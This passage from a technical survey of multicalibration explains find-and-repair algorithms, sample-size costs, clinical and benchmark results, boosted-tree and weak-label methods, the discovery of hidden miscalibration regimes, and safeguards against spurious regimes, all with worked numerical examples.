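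Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) point out in *MCGrad* that papers commonly weight this error by the share of the population that has that score and belongs to that group. With a tolerance of 0.01, cases that make up 1% of the population then pass the test however wrong their scores are, while the original definition allows them an error of only 0.01.

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average score in each group match the group's average true probability. If everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5, a model that gives half of them 0 and the other half 1 is accurate on average, but far from calibrated.

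### Finding and repairing violations

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues looks for a violation, repairs it and starts looking again:

1. Start with a score for every case, either the model's own or 0.5 for everyone. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width $\lambda$.
2. Take the cases of one group that fall in one bin. Call them a cell, and skip it if it contains a very small part of the group.
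3. Compare the cell's average score with the frequency of the event. If they differ by more than the tolerance allows, add the difference to every score in the cell, stopping at 0 or 1.
4. Go through all groups and bins in this way until a full pass changes nothing.
5. Replace each score with the average score in its bin.

The fitted map is the list of updates. A new case goes through the list in order and receives each update's shift if it belongs to that update's group and its current score falls in that update's bin.

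In the example, suppose the collection contains the older, younger, diabetic and non-diabetic patients, and the bins are so narrow that each distinct score has its own. With a tolerance close to zero, the algorithm could make these six updates:

| Update | Cell | Share of patients | New score | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diabetic, score 0.20 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.00180 |
| 2 | Not diabetic, score 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 0.00180 |
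| 3 | Older, score 0.26 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.00064 |
| 4 | Older, score 0.14 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.00256 |
| 5 | Younger, score 0.14 | 40% | 0.10 | 0.00064 |
| 6 | Younger, score 0.26 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.00256 |

Every score is now right, and no adjustment counts twice, because each update is based only on the error that remains after the earlier ones. Update 2 lowers the score for older patients without diabetes from 0.20 to 0.14, further from their risk of 0.30, but update 4 corrects this. With a tolerance of 0.05, the algorithm would skip updates 3 and 5, leaving errors of 0.04.

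The loop always ends because every update brings the scores closer to the true probabilities. Suppose a cell contains a share $\beta$ of the population, its scores are too low by $d$ on average, and the algorithm estimates this gap as $\hat d$. Adding $\hat d$ to every score changes the cell's average error from $d$ to $d-\hat d$ and leaves the spread of the individual errors as it was. The average squared distance to the true probabilities therefore falls by

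$$\beta\,\bigl[d^2-(d-\hat d)^2\bigr].$$

In update 1, $\beta$ is 0.5 and both $d$ and $\hat d$ are 0.06, so the squared error falls by 0.0018. The six falls add up to 0.01, which is all of the original squared error, since every score was off by 0.10. Limiting scores to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the error, because every true probability lies in that range.

An update lowers the squared distance whenever the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the gap. The algorithm acts only on gaps at least twice as large as its possible error, so each update lowers the squared distance by at least a fixed amount. Since the squared distance cannot drop below zero, the number of updates is at most a constant multiple of $1/(\alpha^3\lambda\gamma)$. Each update lowers the Brier score by the same amount as the squared distance, so calibrating more groups does not inherently make predictions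 less accurate.

### What the guarantee costs in data

The argument assumes that the algorithm can estimate each cell's frequency well enough. This is difficult because the grouping of cases into cells depends on earlier updates, which depend on the outcomes in the same calibration set. After many updates, the algorithm may be correcting chance patterns that it created itself. Drawing new data for every update would prevent this but would take far too many cases. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead let the algorithm submit its current average for a cell and receive a slightly noisy correction only if that average is clearly wrong. This limits how much information the algorithm receives about individual calibration cases, and so how far it can overfit them.

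With bins about as wide as the tolerance, the number of labelled cases that is sufficient grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal G|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

The number of groups has little effect, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies the requirement by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. For 1,000 groups, a tolerance of 0.1 and a smallest share of 5%, the expression equals about 195 million, but this omits an unknown constant and so shows only the order of magnitude. Multiaccuracy requires much less, $\log|\mathcal G|/(\alpha^2\gamma)$, or about 14,000 in the same example, because its groups are fixed in advance.

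Later methods need less data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) report in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that, under the share-weighted definition, the minimum sample size grows roughly as $1/\alpha^3$, while algorithms that repeatedly find and repair violations need samples that grow at least as fast as $1/\alpha^4$. The methods that achieve the minimum treat the cases as a sequence in which an opponent chooses the outcomes, then convert the result into an ordinary predictor.

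The algorithm also becomes slow when there are many groups, because it checks every group on every pass. An alternative for very large collections is to train a model to predict where the scores are wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration for such collections is about as hard as finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than chance. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast method works for every collection of groups.

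### Clinical risk scores

No data set discussed below is large enough for the original guarantee to apply at useful tolerances, so only testing can show whether the algorithm works. Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) ran the largest medical test, reported in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*. They adapted the algorithm to two scores that doctors use, the Pooled Cohort Equations (PCE) for cardiovascular disease and FRAX for fractures caused by osteoporosis. The records covered 1,021,041 patients for PCE and 1,116,324 for FRAX. They defined the subgroups by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history.

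They measured calibration-in-the-large, which compares average predicted risk with the observed frequency and equals 1 when the two agree. After a local adjustment, both scores did well overall, with values of 1.01 and 0.99. The subgroups varied much more. The conference version, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019), gives these figures:

| Score | Range of the middle 60% of subgroups, before | After |
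|---|---|---|
| PCE | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.97 to 1.07 |
| FRAX | 0.87 to 1.25 | 0.95 to 1.03 |

The variance between subgroups fell by 98.8% for PCE and 94.3% for FRAX. The scores also became very slightly better at ranking patients by risk.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* notes in its review of the study that the test used 30% of the patients, whom the algorithm had not seen, and that no subgroup had fewer than 5,000 members. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement. Calibration-in-the-large compares averages, so it measures multiaccuracy, the weaker condition. The figures are strong evidence that the average risks in the subgroups became accurate, but weaker evidence of calibration at every score. The same review points out that all patients came from one health provider, so the test does not show whether the corrections would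 hold elsewhere. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) later examined this question for multiaccuracy in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*.

### A comparison with simpler methods

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether such algorithms beat what a practitioner would do anyway. They used five tabular, two text and two image data sets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. The groups included "Black women" in income data, comments mentioning Muslims in toxic-language data, and product reviews containing the word "book". Each group made up more than 0.5% of its data set.

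In this test, any cases used for correction had to come out of the training set, while the uncorrected model could train on the full set. Hansen and colleagues tried the algorithm described above and a newer family of algorithms based on a game in which one player looks for groups with wrong scores and the other adjusts the scores. They ran the algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data and 1,700 times on images and text, mostly to try different settings. For each algorithm, they then selected the settings that gave the worst group the lowest smoothed calibration error on validation data.

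| Model and data | Uncorrected | Hébert-Johnson | Game-based | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest, medical survey | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.081 | 0.078 |

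Hansen and colleagues conclude that the algorithms brought no significant improvement for neural networks on tabular data. On the medical survey, the difference between 0.086 and 0.076 is smaller than the standard deviation across the five random splits, and on three other data sets the gains were between 0 and 0.01. On mortgage applications, however, worst-group error fell by 0.03 to 0.07 for neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, so the conclusion is a little too strong. The improvement also came with lower accuracy. Worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data was used for correction, but accuracy was then about 2 percentage points lower than with 10%, where it was highest.

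Some of the measured error is also noise from small groups. The medical survey has about 11,000 people, so the smallest permitted group would have 55. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.04 in a group of that size, and a larger one in the part of the group used for testing.

Models with poorly calibrated scores improved more. Worst-group error almost always fell by at least 0.05 for support vector machines, single decision trees and naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats all inputs as independent. Isotonic regression, which does not use group information, often did about as well.

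The medical survey results for these models need care, though. The row for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm is identical for all six kinds of model, down to the standard deviations, and the game-based row is identical for three of them. The most likely reason is that the selected settings assigned all the training data to the correction, so the original model contributed nothing. The algorithm's accuracy of 83.5% fits this explanation, since about 17% of the people in the survey are positive cases and always predicting "negative" would be right 83% of the time. The drop from 0.287 to 0.104 for naive Bayes therefore probably comes from replacing the model's scores with new ones based mainly on the groups.

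On images and text, the Hébert-Johnson algorithm lowered worst-group error in five of six experiments. The largest improvement was from 0.07 to 0.02, for a vision transformer that looks for cancer in tissue images from the Camelyon17 collection. The smallest was on Civil Comments, where the algorithm's error was 0.043 and isotonic regression's was 0.032. On Amazon reviews, the algorithm had a lower error than isotonic regression (0.047 against 0.078), but it also reduced accuracy from 86.7% to 84.8%. Isotonic regression improved on the uncorrected model in four of the six experiments.

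Good results depended on finding the right settings. The game-based family needed at least 15 different configurations across 30 tabular experiments, and searching for them could take hours. Reusing the training data instead of holding some out usually brought no benefit, and on credit data it often raised worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.10. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend first trying isotonic regression or another pooled map and checking whether worst-group error is already low enough.

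### Whether ordinary training is enough

In theory, training alone might produce multicalibrated scores. Suppose a network's scores are wrong in some group, and a small network can recognise the group's members. Adding the small network to the original and shifting the group's scores would produce a slightly larger network with a lower loss. So if no slightly larger network has a noticeably lower loss, no such group can exist. Hansen and colleagues cite a proof of this kind by Błasiok and others, but note that it relies on an idealised form of training.

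The proof also doesn't specify exactly which groups it covers. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain that minimising the loss over networks of a given depth implies multicalibration for groups that some smaller network can recognise, without saying how much smaller. The proof concerns loss on the whole population, not on the training data, so a large network that has overfitted may be more overconfident in some groups than in others. This could be why the algorithms helped with large image and text models in Hansen and colleagues' experiments.

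The argument also does not apply to a model that did not minimise a proper loss on the population where people use it. Support vector machines minimise a loss that is not proper, and naive Bayes does not fit the probability of the outcome directly. The two clinical scores are fixed formulas that earlier researchers fitted to other patients, so training could not have calibrated them for immigrant groups in Barda and colleagues' records. Adjusting the scores' overall level did not calibrate them for those groups either.

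Explicit multicalibration will therefore probably add little to a well-trained model used on tabular data like its training data. The case for it is stronger when the model comes from elsewhere or has visibly overfitted, and when the groups are large enough to measure the calibration error.

### Boosted trees in place of a list of groups

The algorithms so far need someone to write down the groups. Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that engineers struggle to do so, and designed MCGrad to work from a list of features such as age and country. It uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones have left. In round $t$, the trees $h_t$ receive both the features $x$ and the previous round's score $f_{t-1}(x)$. With $F_{t-1}$ as the logit of that score, the new score is

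$$f_t(x)=\sigma\bigl(\theta_t\,[F_{t-1}(x)+h_t(x,f_{t-1}(x))]\bigr).$$

Because the previous score is an input, a tree can split on age and then on score, and find cells like "older, score 0.14" without anyone listing them. The factor $\theta_t$ is usually close to 1 and corrects for boosting's deliberately small steps. One round is generally not enough, because it repairs errors at the old scores but may create new ones at the new scores.

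MCGrad measures log loss on validation data after each round and stops when the loss rises. If it rises in the first round, MCGrad keeps the original scores. MCGrad also doesn't create a leaf if the sum of $f(1-f)$ over the leaf's training cases is too small. Without this rule, a tree could isolate a few low-scored cases that all happen to be negative and push their probability towards zero.

On 11 tabular data sets, Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression and measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group. They tested the short lists of groups from Hansen and colleagues and, separately, a very large number of feature combinations.

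| Method | Average reduction, many combinations | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Trees of depth two, with listed groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson | 1.4% | 36% |

The comparison on many combinations favours MCGrad because it used the features, while two of its rivals used only the listed groups. On the listed groups, MCGrad was best on five of the 11 data sets, and its average lead over the next method was small. MCGrad also benefits from starting with a logistic regression, because its boosted trees can learn patterns that the regression cannot. Part of the gain, including a 10.4% lower log loss, may therefore come simply from having a better model.

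Meta's production tests avoid that last problem. On one platform, Meta compared 27 boosted-tree models that used Platt scaling with versions of the same models that used MCGrad, on live traffic. The MCGrad versions did significantly better in 24 cases. On a second platform, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models, by 1.39% in the median case, and halved the median ECE. Those models had no other recalibration, so a pooled map might have achieved much of the improvement in ECE. ECE rose by at least 7.6% for a tenth of the models, and by at least 26% for a tenth in a second round of tests. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad cases and traced most to data setup mistakes, such as training and test sets from clearly different populations. They warn that MCGrad can do harm when the relation between features and outcome changes, because multicalibration withstands only some kinds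 of dataset shift.

Tax and colleagues' results contradict Hansen and colleagues' finding that isotonic regression is often competitive less than they say. On the two smallest data sets, with 11,079 and 30,000 cases, MCGrad reduced the error by only 2.8% and 4%. The largest reduction, 93%, came on a data set of 3.2 million cases, 16 times as large as any tabular set in the earlier study. With that much data, smaller errors become detectable and a flexible map can learn to correct them. The base model matters as well, because Hansen and colleagues' weak results for tabular data mostly concern models that were already well calibrated.

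Globus-Harris and Livni Navon supply a general theory for this kind of algorithm, which they call augmented feature boosting. Their version replaces the current score $u$ with $a(x,u)$, choosing the function $a$ that minimises squared error, and stops when no available function lowers it enough. What it guarantees depends on which functions are available:

- If they can add a multiple of a group's indicator to $u$, the final scores are multiaccurate.
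- If they can also limit this shift to cases whose current score lies in a given interval, the scores are multicalibrated after one final rounding into bins.

The earlier algorithms round the scores at every iteration, so a bad choice of bin width affects all later iterations. This method rounds only at the end, so one can try several widths. The final rounding is unavoidable, because if almost every case has its own score, exact calibration at each score becomes a condition on single cases. The method also does not necessarily need less data than the usual $1/\alpha^4$, because its functions must be flexible enough to replace the bins, and more flexible functions take more data to fit.

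### Correction from incomplete labels

All these methods need calibration cases with known outcomes, which small groups often lack. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to manage with less. Suppose a hospital has a register of confirmed cases of a disease and a sample of other records in which nobody knows who has it. Let $A$ be a cell, meaning a group within a range of scores, and let $\pi$ be the share of the population with the disease. Then

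$$E[\mathbf 1_A\,(Y-S)]=\pi\,P(A\mid Y=1)-E[\mathbf 1_A\,S].$$

The left side is the calibration error in the cell, weighted by its share of the population. The first term on the right requires only confirmed cases, and the second requires only scores. Suppose 10% of the population has the disease, and a cell contains 6% of the confirmed cases and 4% of the population, with an average score of 0.20. The weighted error is $0.006-0.008=-0.002$. Dividing by 0.04 gives an error of −0.05, so 15% of the people in the cell have the disease and the scores are 5 percentage points too high on average.

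The method treats $\pi$ as known or separately estimated, and the result is sensitive to it. If 13% of the population had the disease, the frequency in the cell would be 19.5% and the scores would be almost right. The confirmed cases must also be typical of everyone with the disease, so a register that mostly contains severe cases would distort the correction.

Even two unlabeled samples can be enough to estimate how common a disease is in a cell, if the disease is known to be more common in one sample than in the other. Suppose 30% of patients have it at one clinic and 10% at another, and a cell contains 8% of the first clinic's patients and 6% of the second's. If sick patients look alike at both clinics, and healthy ones do too, these figures give two equations for two unknowns, the shares of sick and healthy patients who fall in the cell. Solving them gives 15% of the sick and 5% of the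 healthy, so 56% of the first clinic's patients in the cell have the disease.

Futami and Ishida use such estimates in a find-and-repair algorithm. In their experiments on real data, the estimated multicalibration error could come close to the error computed from full labels. Weak labels could also improve models trained on full labels, so a hospital might correct an existing model without paying for a new labelled calibration set. Models trained on weak labels were often less well calibrated.

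## Finding regimes that nobody has labelled

Every method described so far needs someone to supply the groups, or at least the features that define them. This is difficult for text and images. A language model might be overconfident on questions with a tempting wrong answer and underconfident on oddly phrased ones, and the data may have no column for either property. Existing labels, such as the subject of an exam question, may also not match the regimes where calibration differs. The alternative is to search for regimes using only the inputs, the scores and the outcomes.

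### Estimating the error at every input

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, start from each case's residual, which is its outcome minus its confidence, $r_i=y_i-s_i$. The miscalibration field is the average residual at each input:

$$\delta(x)=E[Y-S\mid X=x].$$

A negative value means overconfidence and a positive one underconfidence. In the two-regime example, the field is 0.15 in A and −0.15 in B. A single residual reveals little about the field, because in both regimes a correct answer scored 0.80 has a residual of 0.20 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.80. The method therefore averages the residuals of similar inputs:

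$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)},\qquad k(x,x_i)=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The local calibration error of Luo and colleagues uses a similar average, but only over cases in the same confidence bin and with features fixed in advance. Here, a small neural network $\phi$ learns which inputs to treat as similar. For a language model, $\phi$ converts the model's internal state at the end of the prompt into 128 numbers.

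Training adjusts $\phi$ to maximise the average of $\hat\delta(x_i)^2$. This average is zero if every neighbourhood contains equal numbers of cases from A and B, because their residuals cancel out. It rises to $0.15^2=0.0225$ if $\phi$ separates the regimes, which is also the improvement in Brier score from knowing the regime.

However, $\phi$ could score much higher by isolating every case, so that each estimate is just the case's own residual. The average would then be $0.8\times0.20^2+0.2\times0.80^2=0.16$, seven times as high, but the estimates would mostly be noise. To prevent this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compute each case's neighbourhood mass $m_i=\sum_j k(x_i,x_j)$ and add a penalty to the training loss:

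$$-\frac1n\sum_i\hat\delta(x_i)^2+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i\max(0,\,20-m_i)^2.$$

A mass of 20 is equivalent to 20 cases at the same point. In the example, an average over 20 cases from one regime would have a variance of about 0.007 due to chance, well below the signal of 0.0225. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that the variance is at most a constant divided by the mass, but only for a $\phi$ chosen without looking at the outcomes. They don't prove that the learned $\phi$ finds the true regimes. They choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ using the Brier score of $s+\hat\delta$ on validation data, which doesn't require knowing the true field.

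The field can also correct the scores. Simply adding it could produce a probability above 1 or below 0, so they use a bounded correction:

$$\tilde s=\begin{cases}s-s\tanh(\alpha|\hat\delta|)&\text{if }\hat\delta<0,\\ s+(1-s)\tanh(\alpha|\hat\delta|)&\text{if }\hat\delta\ge0.\end{cases}$$

$\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1, so the corrected score always stays in range. But the same $\alpha$, chosen on validation data, applies to all cases. In the two-regime example, the right $\alpha$ is about 6.5 in A and 1.3 in B. The single value with the lowest Brier score is about 1.5, which gives 0.84 in A and 0.62 in B. Adding the field directly would give the correct values, 0.95 and 0.65, so simple addition, clipped at 0 and 1, is a useful comparison for the bounded correction.

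### Evidence from synthetic data and language models

The first test used 10,000 synthetic points in three clusters. The model was overconfident in one cluster, underconfident in another and calibrated in the third, so its overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. On test points, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field. In a second test, the error rose and fell in waves across the inputs, and the method did well unless the waves were both weak and close together. A larger network trained to predict the residuals directly failed once there were four or more waves. However, these inputs had only two dimensions, which makes neighbours much easier to find than in text.

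Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then studied 12 base language models (models not further trained on instructions or human feedback) from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Three of the four data sets contained multiple-choice questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicted which of two responses a person had preferred. They learned the field on 80% of each data set and used 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They called the region where the field was below −0.05 overconfident and the region where it was above 0.05 underconfident. The worst-slice gap is the smoothed ECE of the worse region minus that of the whole test set.

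The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 combinations of model and data set. For Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, it was 0.13 in a region that held 36% of the test cases. Existing labels did not explain the regions well. HH-RLHF's division into helpfulness and harmlessness missed much of the error. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, the regions found for Qwen3-8B mixed subjects.

According to the paper's text, the worse region held 41% of the test cases on average in these 18 combinations. But the sizes it lists for each combination average only 26%, and five of them are below 12%. The smallest region, for a Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, held 0.7% of roughly 1,200 test cases, or about eight questions, which is far too few to establish a regime.

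The comparison with isotonic regression is better evidence that context matters once the score is known than a gap in error between a region and the whole test set. If a model is overconfident only at high scores, the field will be negative there and the high-scoring cases will show such a gap, but a pooled map could correct it. Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration but often made it worse for cases that were already well calibrated. The local correction reduced the error in both regions and did little harm elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worse region was larger when the field varied more between inputs, as expected if the field had found real regimes. The test somewhat favours the local correction, because the same field defines the regions and corrects the scores, and the comparison included no other conditional maps.

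The results may not carry over to the models most people use, because later training changes calibration. The method also needs a yes-or-no outcome, so it does not yet cover open-ended answers. The test cases were drawn at random from the same data as the training cases, so the experiments do not show whether the regimes persist when the data change.

### Clusters found without outcomes

*Clustered Calibration* finds groups without using the outcomes. It represents each case by how the model processed it, such as the leaf it reached in each tree of a boosted-tree model or its activations inside a neural network. K-means then divides the cases into a few clusters, four by default, by placing cluster centres so that cases lie close to their nearest centre. Each cluster gets its own map, shrunk towards a pooled one as in partial pooling. A new case's corrected score is a weighted average of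 all the maps' outputs, with each map's weight proportional to $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the cosine distance from the case to that map's cluster centre.

The weighted average avoids jumps at cluster boundaries, but its weights are very even. Suppose the centres of two clusters, A and B, are at a cosine distance of 1, meaning they point in unrelated directions. A's map then gets a weight of only 73% for a case at the centre of A. The same weights are used to fit the maps, so each map is also fitted partly to the other cluster's data. Even with unlimited data and no shrinkage, the method would return 0.83 in A and 0.77 in B, instead of 0.95 and 0.65.

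The gains were small. Averaged over six tabular data sets, Platt scaling reduced log loss from 0.3756 to 0.2998, and the best clustered version of it reached 0.2983. Compared with the best pooled map for each data set and model size, clustering improved log loss by 0.49% and the Brier score by 0.12% on average. Log loss improved in all 36 comparisons, but the best clustered version was chosen from more candidates than the best pooled map. Clustering without shrinkage raised log loss by 1.29% on the two data sets tested, so it could easily do more harm than good.

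ECE got worse by 4.56% on average, though this varied a lot between data sets. The paper uses an example to argue that ECE can be misleading here. Suppose a model scores everyone 0.50, but the event's frequency is 0.70 in one region and 0.30 in another. Changing the scores to 0.60 and 0.40 lowers log loss from 0.693 to 0.632 but raises ECE from 0 to 0.10. The original ECE was misleading because the errors of 0.20 in the two regions cancelled out, as in the two-regime example. The new ECE of 0.10 is the correct size of the remaining errors.

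Clusters can differ in ways unrelated to calibration. In data on strokes, one cluster was mostly people aged 60 to 78 and had a stroke rate of 14.9%, while another was mostly people aged 13 to 29 and had no strokes. The model's scores could already reflect this difference in risk. For film reviews, the clusters' reliability curves nearly coincided, and clustering reduced log loss only from 0.328 to 0.324. Fitting a separate map to each range of confidence, with no context variable, reduced it to 0.300.

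Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's results suggest the same limitation. They found a positive worst-slice gap in 80% of combinations when they measured similarity with the learned $\phi$, and in 58% when they used the language models' unaltered internal states instead. Inputs that a model represents similarly can have different calibration errors, so a method that uses the outcomes can find regimes that clustering misses.

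### Learning which temperature to use

*MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) uses the outcomes to learn groups for a model that learns new classes in stages. At each stage the model trains on the new classes and a small store of old examples. It partly forgets the old classes, so its accuracy on them falls, but its confidence doesn't fall as much.

Their method uses a one-layer network to assign each case to one of two temperatures. The network's inputs are:

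- all the class probabilities;
- the total probability of the old classes and that of the new ones;
- the margin, which is the difference between the two largest logits.

The margin is useful because of the forgetting. In a model trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at once, the best temperature was close to 2 at every margin. In the model trained in stages, the best temperature rose from 1.58 for the smallest margins to 3.82 for the largest.

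The network cannot learn directly from a hard choice between temperatures, because small changes to its weights usually leave the choice unchanged. Training therefore uses a weighted mixture of the two corrected probabilities for each case. It minimises log loss plus a penalty on the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group. After training, the network assigns each case to its more likely group. The method learns the groups on one half of the validation data and refits the temperatures on the other half.

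On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues compared several ways to form the groups. These are the ECEs averaged over the ten stages:

| Temperatures | ECE |
|---|---|
| One for all cases | 6.03% |
| Two, by true class (old or new) | 5.97% |
| One for each stage in which a class was introduced | 5.91% |
| Two, by K-means clusters of the network's inputs | 5.41% |
| Two, by learned groups (MT-CC) | 4.49% |

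The second and third rows use the true class, which nobody would know in practice, and they still barely improve on a single temperature. Forgetting causes the miscalibration, but knowing which classes are old is not enough to correct it. Clustering achieved about 40% of the gain from learned groups. Two methods that predict a temperature for each case from the same inputs had ECEs of 6.55% and 6.88%, so choosing between two temperatures worked better here. Three or four groups gave no further gain, and with five the ECE rose to 4.79%.

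Learned groups also reduced ECE from 15.34% to 10.18% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.96% to 15.82% on Tiny-ImageNet, though both remaining errors are large. The choice of calibration data mattered more than the groups. On CIFAR-100, fitting a single temperature only to images of the new classes gave an ECE of 16.13%, and fitting two temperatures to them gave 15.96%. Fitting a single temperature to data that also represented the old classes reduced ECE to 6.03%, and learned groups reduced it by another 1.5 points.

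For the model trained on all classes at once, the network put every case in the same group, as a method for finding groups should be able to do when there are none to find. The ECE was 0.87% with or without the network.

### How a search creates false regimes

A search that uses the outcomes can find regimes that do not exist, for the same reason that the worst of many known groups looks worse than it is. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 regions of 200 cases each, with little overlap between them. Even if the model is perfectly calibrated and scores every case 0.80, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy will be about 0.10. A search that could pick any set of cases could select only the wrong answers and report a region with zero accuracy. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (2020) makes the more general point that, with no limit on the candidate tests, infinitely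 many will reject calibration just because the sample is finite.

The simplest safeguard is to choose the region on one part of the data and measure its error on another. If the analyst splits the data in half and uses the first half to pick one region, the second half contains about 100 cases from that region. A gap of 0.08 there is statistically significant at the 5% level. Without the split, a standard correction for 1,000 comparisons would require a gap of about 0.115, even with all 200 cases. However, the analyst is more likely to pick the wrong region with only half the data. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, using one half of the data to choose where to test and the other half to run the test was still more powerful than testing at a point fixed in advance.

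Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, splits the data three ways. One part fits the model, a second trains boosted trees to find where its predictions are wrong, and a third tests what the trees found. The trees produce a single function $g$ of the inputs, and the test checks whether

$$E[(Y-S)\,g(X)]=0,$$

which must hold for every $g$ if the scores equal the true probabilities. Earlier tests checked many functions at once and lost power with each one they added. Gatti found that the single function detected errors reliably in synthetic car-insurance data.

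An estimated miscalibration field can serve as $g$. In the two-regime example, the true field would give an average of 0.0225, which would reach two standard errors with about 25 held-out cases. Testing for an effect of context beyond the score requires applying a pooled map first, because otherwise the test also detects errors that depend only on the score.

Sometimes it is enough to know that a problem exists. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) tests whether too many cases have scores that differ from the true probability by more than a set tolerance, without identifying exactly which ones.

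A second safeguard, label permutation, works like the permutation test for known groups, but it shuffles the outcomes and repeats the entire search. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did this 20 times for each of six combinations of model and data set, shuffling the training and validation outcomes but not the test outcomes. The real gaps ranged from 0.049 to 0.135. After shuffling, the average gap was close to zero in three combinations and 0.025, 0.040 and 0.063 in the others. The real gap was clearly larger in every combination, but all six had already shown moderate or strong variation, and the researchers did not check most of the 18 combinations with large gaps.

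Shuffling all the outcomes together removes the regimes, but it also breaks the link between scores and outcomes. Suppose half of all outcomes are positive. After shuffling, cases scored 0.90 will be positive only half the time, so their average residual will be −0.40, while cases scored 0.10 will have an average residual of 0.40. The search will then divide the cases by score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the variation in the shuffled fields to random fluctuations, but at least some of it must come from this effect. Shuffling only among cases with similar scores, as the test for known groups does, would avoid this.

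Repeating the search with different random seeds is a weaker check. In the same six combinations, the estimated fields correlated at 0.81 to 0.98 between seeds, and the sign of the field agreed for 79% to 91% of cases. The result therefore depends little on how training started. But all the runs learned from the same outcomes, so they could agree on a pattern that arose by chance.

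## Recalibrating when the current regime is uncertain

A map that depends on the regime needs to receive the regime when the model makes its prediction. A hospital's name arrives with the patient, but a regime found by searching past data may be hard to recognise in a new case, and a forecast for next Friday depends on a regime that has not begun yet. The usual solution is to estimate a probability for each regime and mix the corrections:

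$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{r} p(y\mid x,r)\,p(r).$$

Here $x$ is the raw forecast, $p(y\mid x,r)$ is the corrected forecast for regime $r$, and $p(r)$ is the probability of being in that regime, which changes from case to case. The values of $p(r)$ add up to one over the known regimes, so the formula gives no weight to a regime absent from the calibration data.

### One guess or a mixture

Suppose that, in the two-regime example, a detector identifies the regime correctly 80% of the time in both A and B. One could act on its guess and return that regime's accuracy, 0.95 for A or 0.65 for B. But when the guess is A, 20% of the cases really come from B, so the accuracy among them is

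$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.65=0.89.$$

When the guess is B, the accuracy is 0.71. Mixing by probability returns exactly these figures.

| Map | Score if the guess is A | Score if the guess is B | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1600 |
| Acting on the guess | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.1555 |
| Mixing by probability | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.1519 |
| True regime known | – | – | 0.1375 |

Mixing achieves 36% of the possible gain, and acting on the guess achieves 20%. For a detector that is right with probability $a$, the gains over the pooled map are

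$$0.0225\,(2a-1)^2\ \text{(mixing)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.0225\,(4a-3)\ \text{(guess)}.$$

Mixing the calibration maps for the possible regimes never does worse than using the pooled map, but applying only the map for the regime the detector guesses does worse than the pooled map whenever the detector is right less than 75% of the time.

Worst-group calibration error gives the opposite ranking, with acting on the guess ahead of mixing. Within each true regime, the ECE is 0.06 for acting on the guess and 0.096 for mixing, because mixing makes a small error in most cases while guessing makes a large error of 0.30 in a fifth of them. The Brier score favours mixing because it penalises large errors more. Neither map is calibrated within the true regimes, and no map that relies on this detector could be.

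How common each regime is also matters. If B made up only 10% of cases, the same detector would be right in 31% of the cases it assigned to B. Prediction accuracy in those cases would be 0.86, but treating the detector's guess as certain would still give a confidence score of 0.65.

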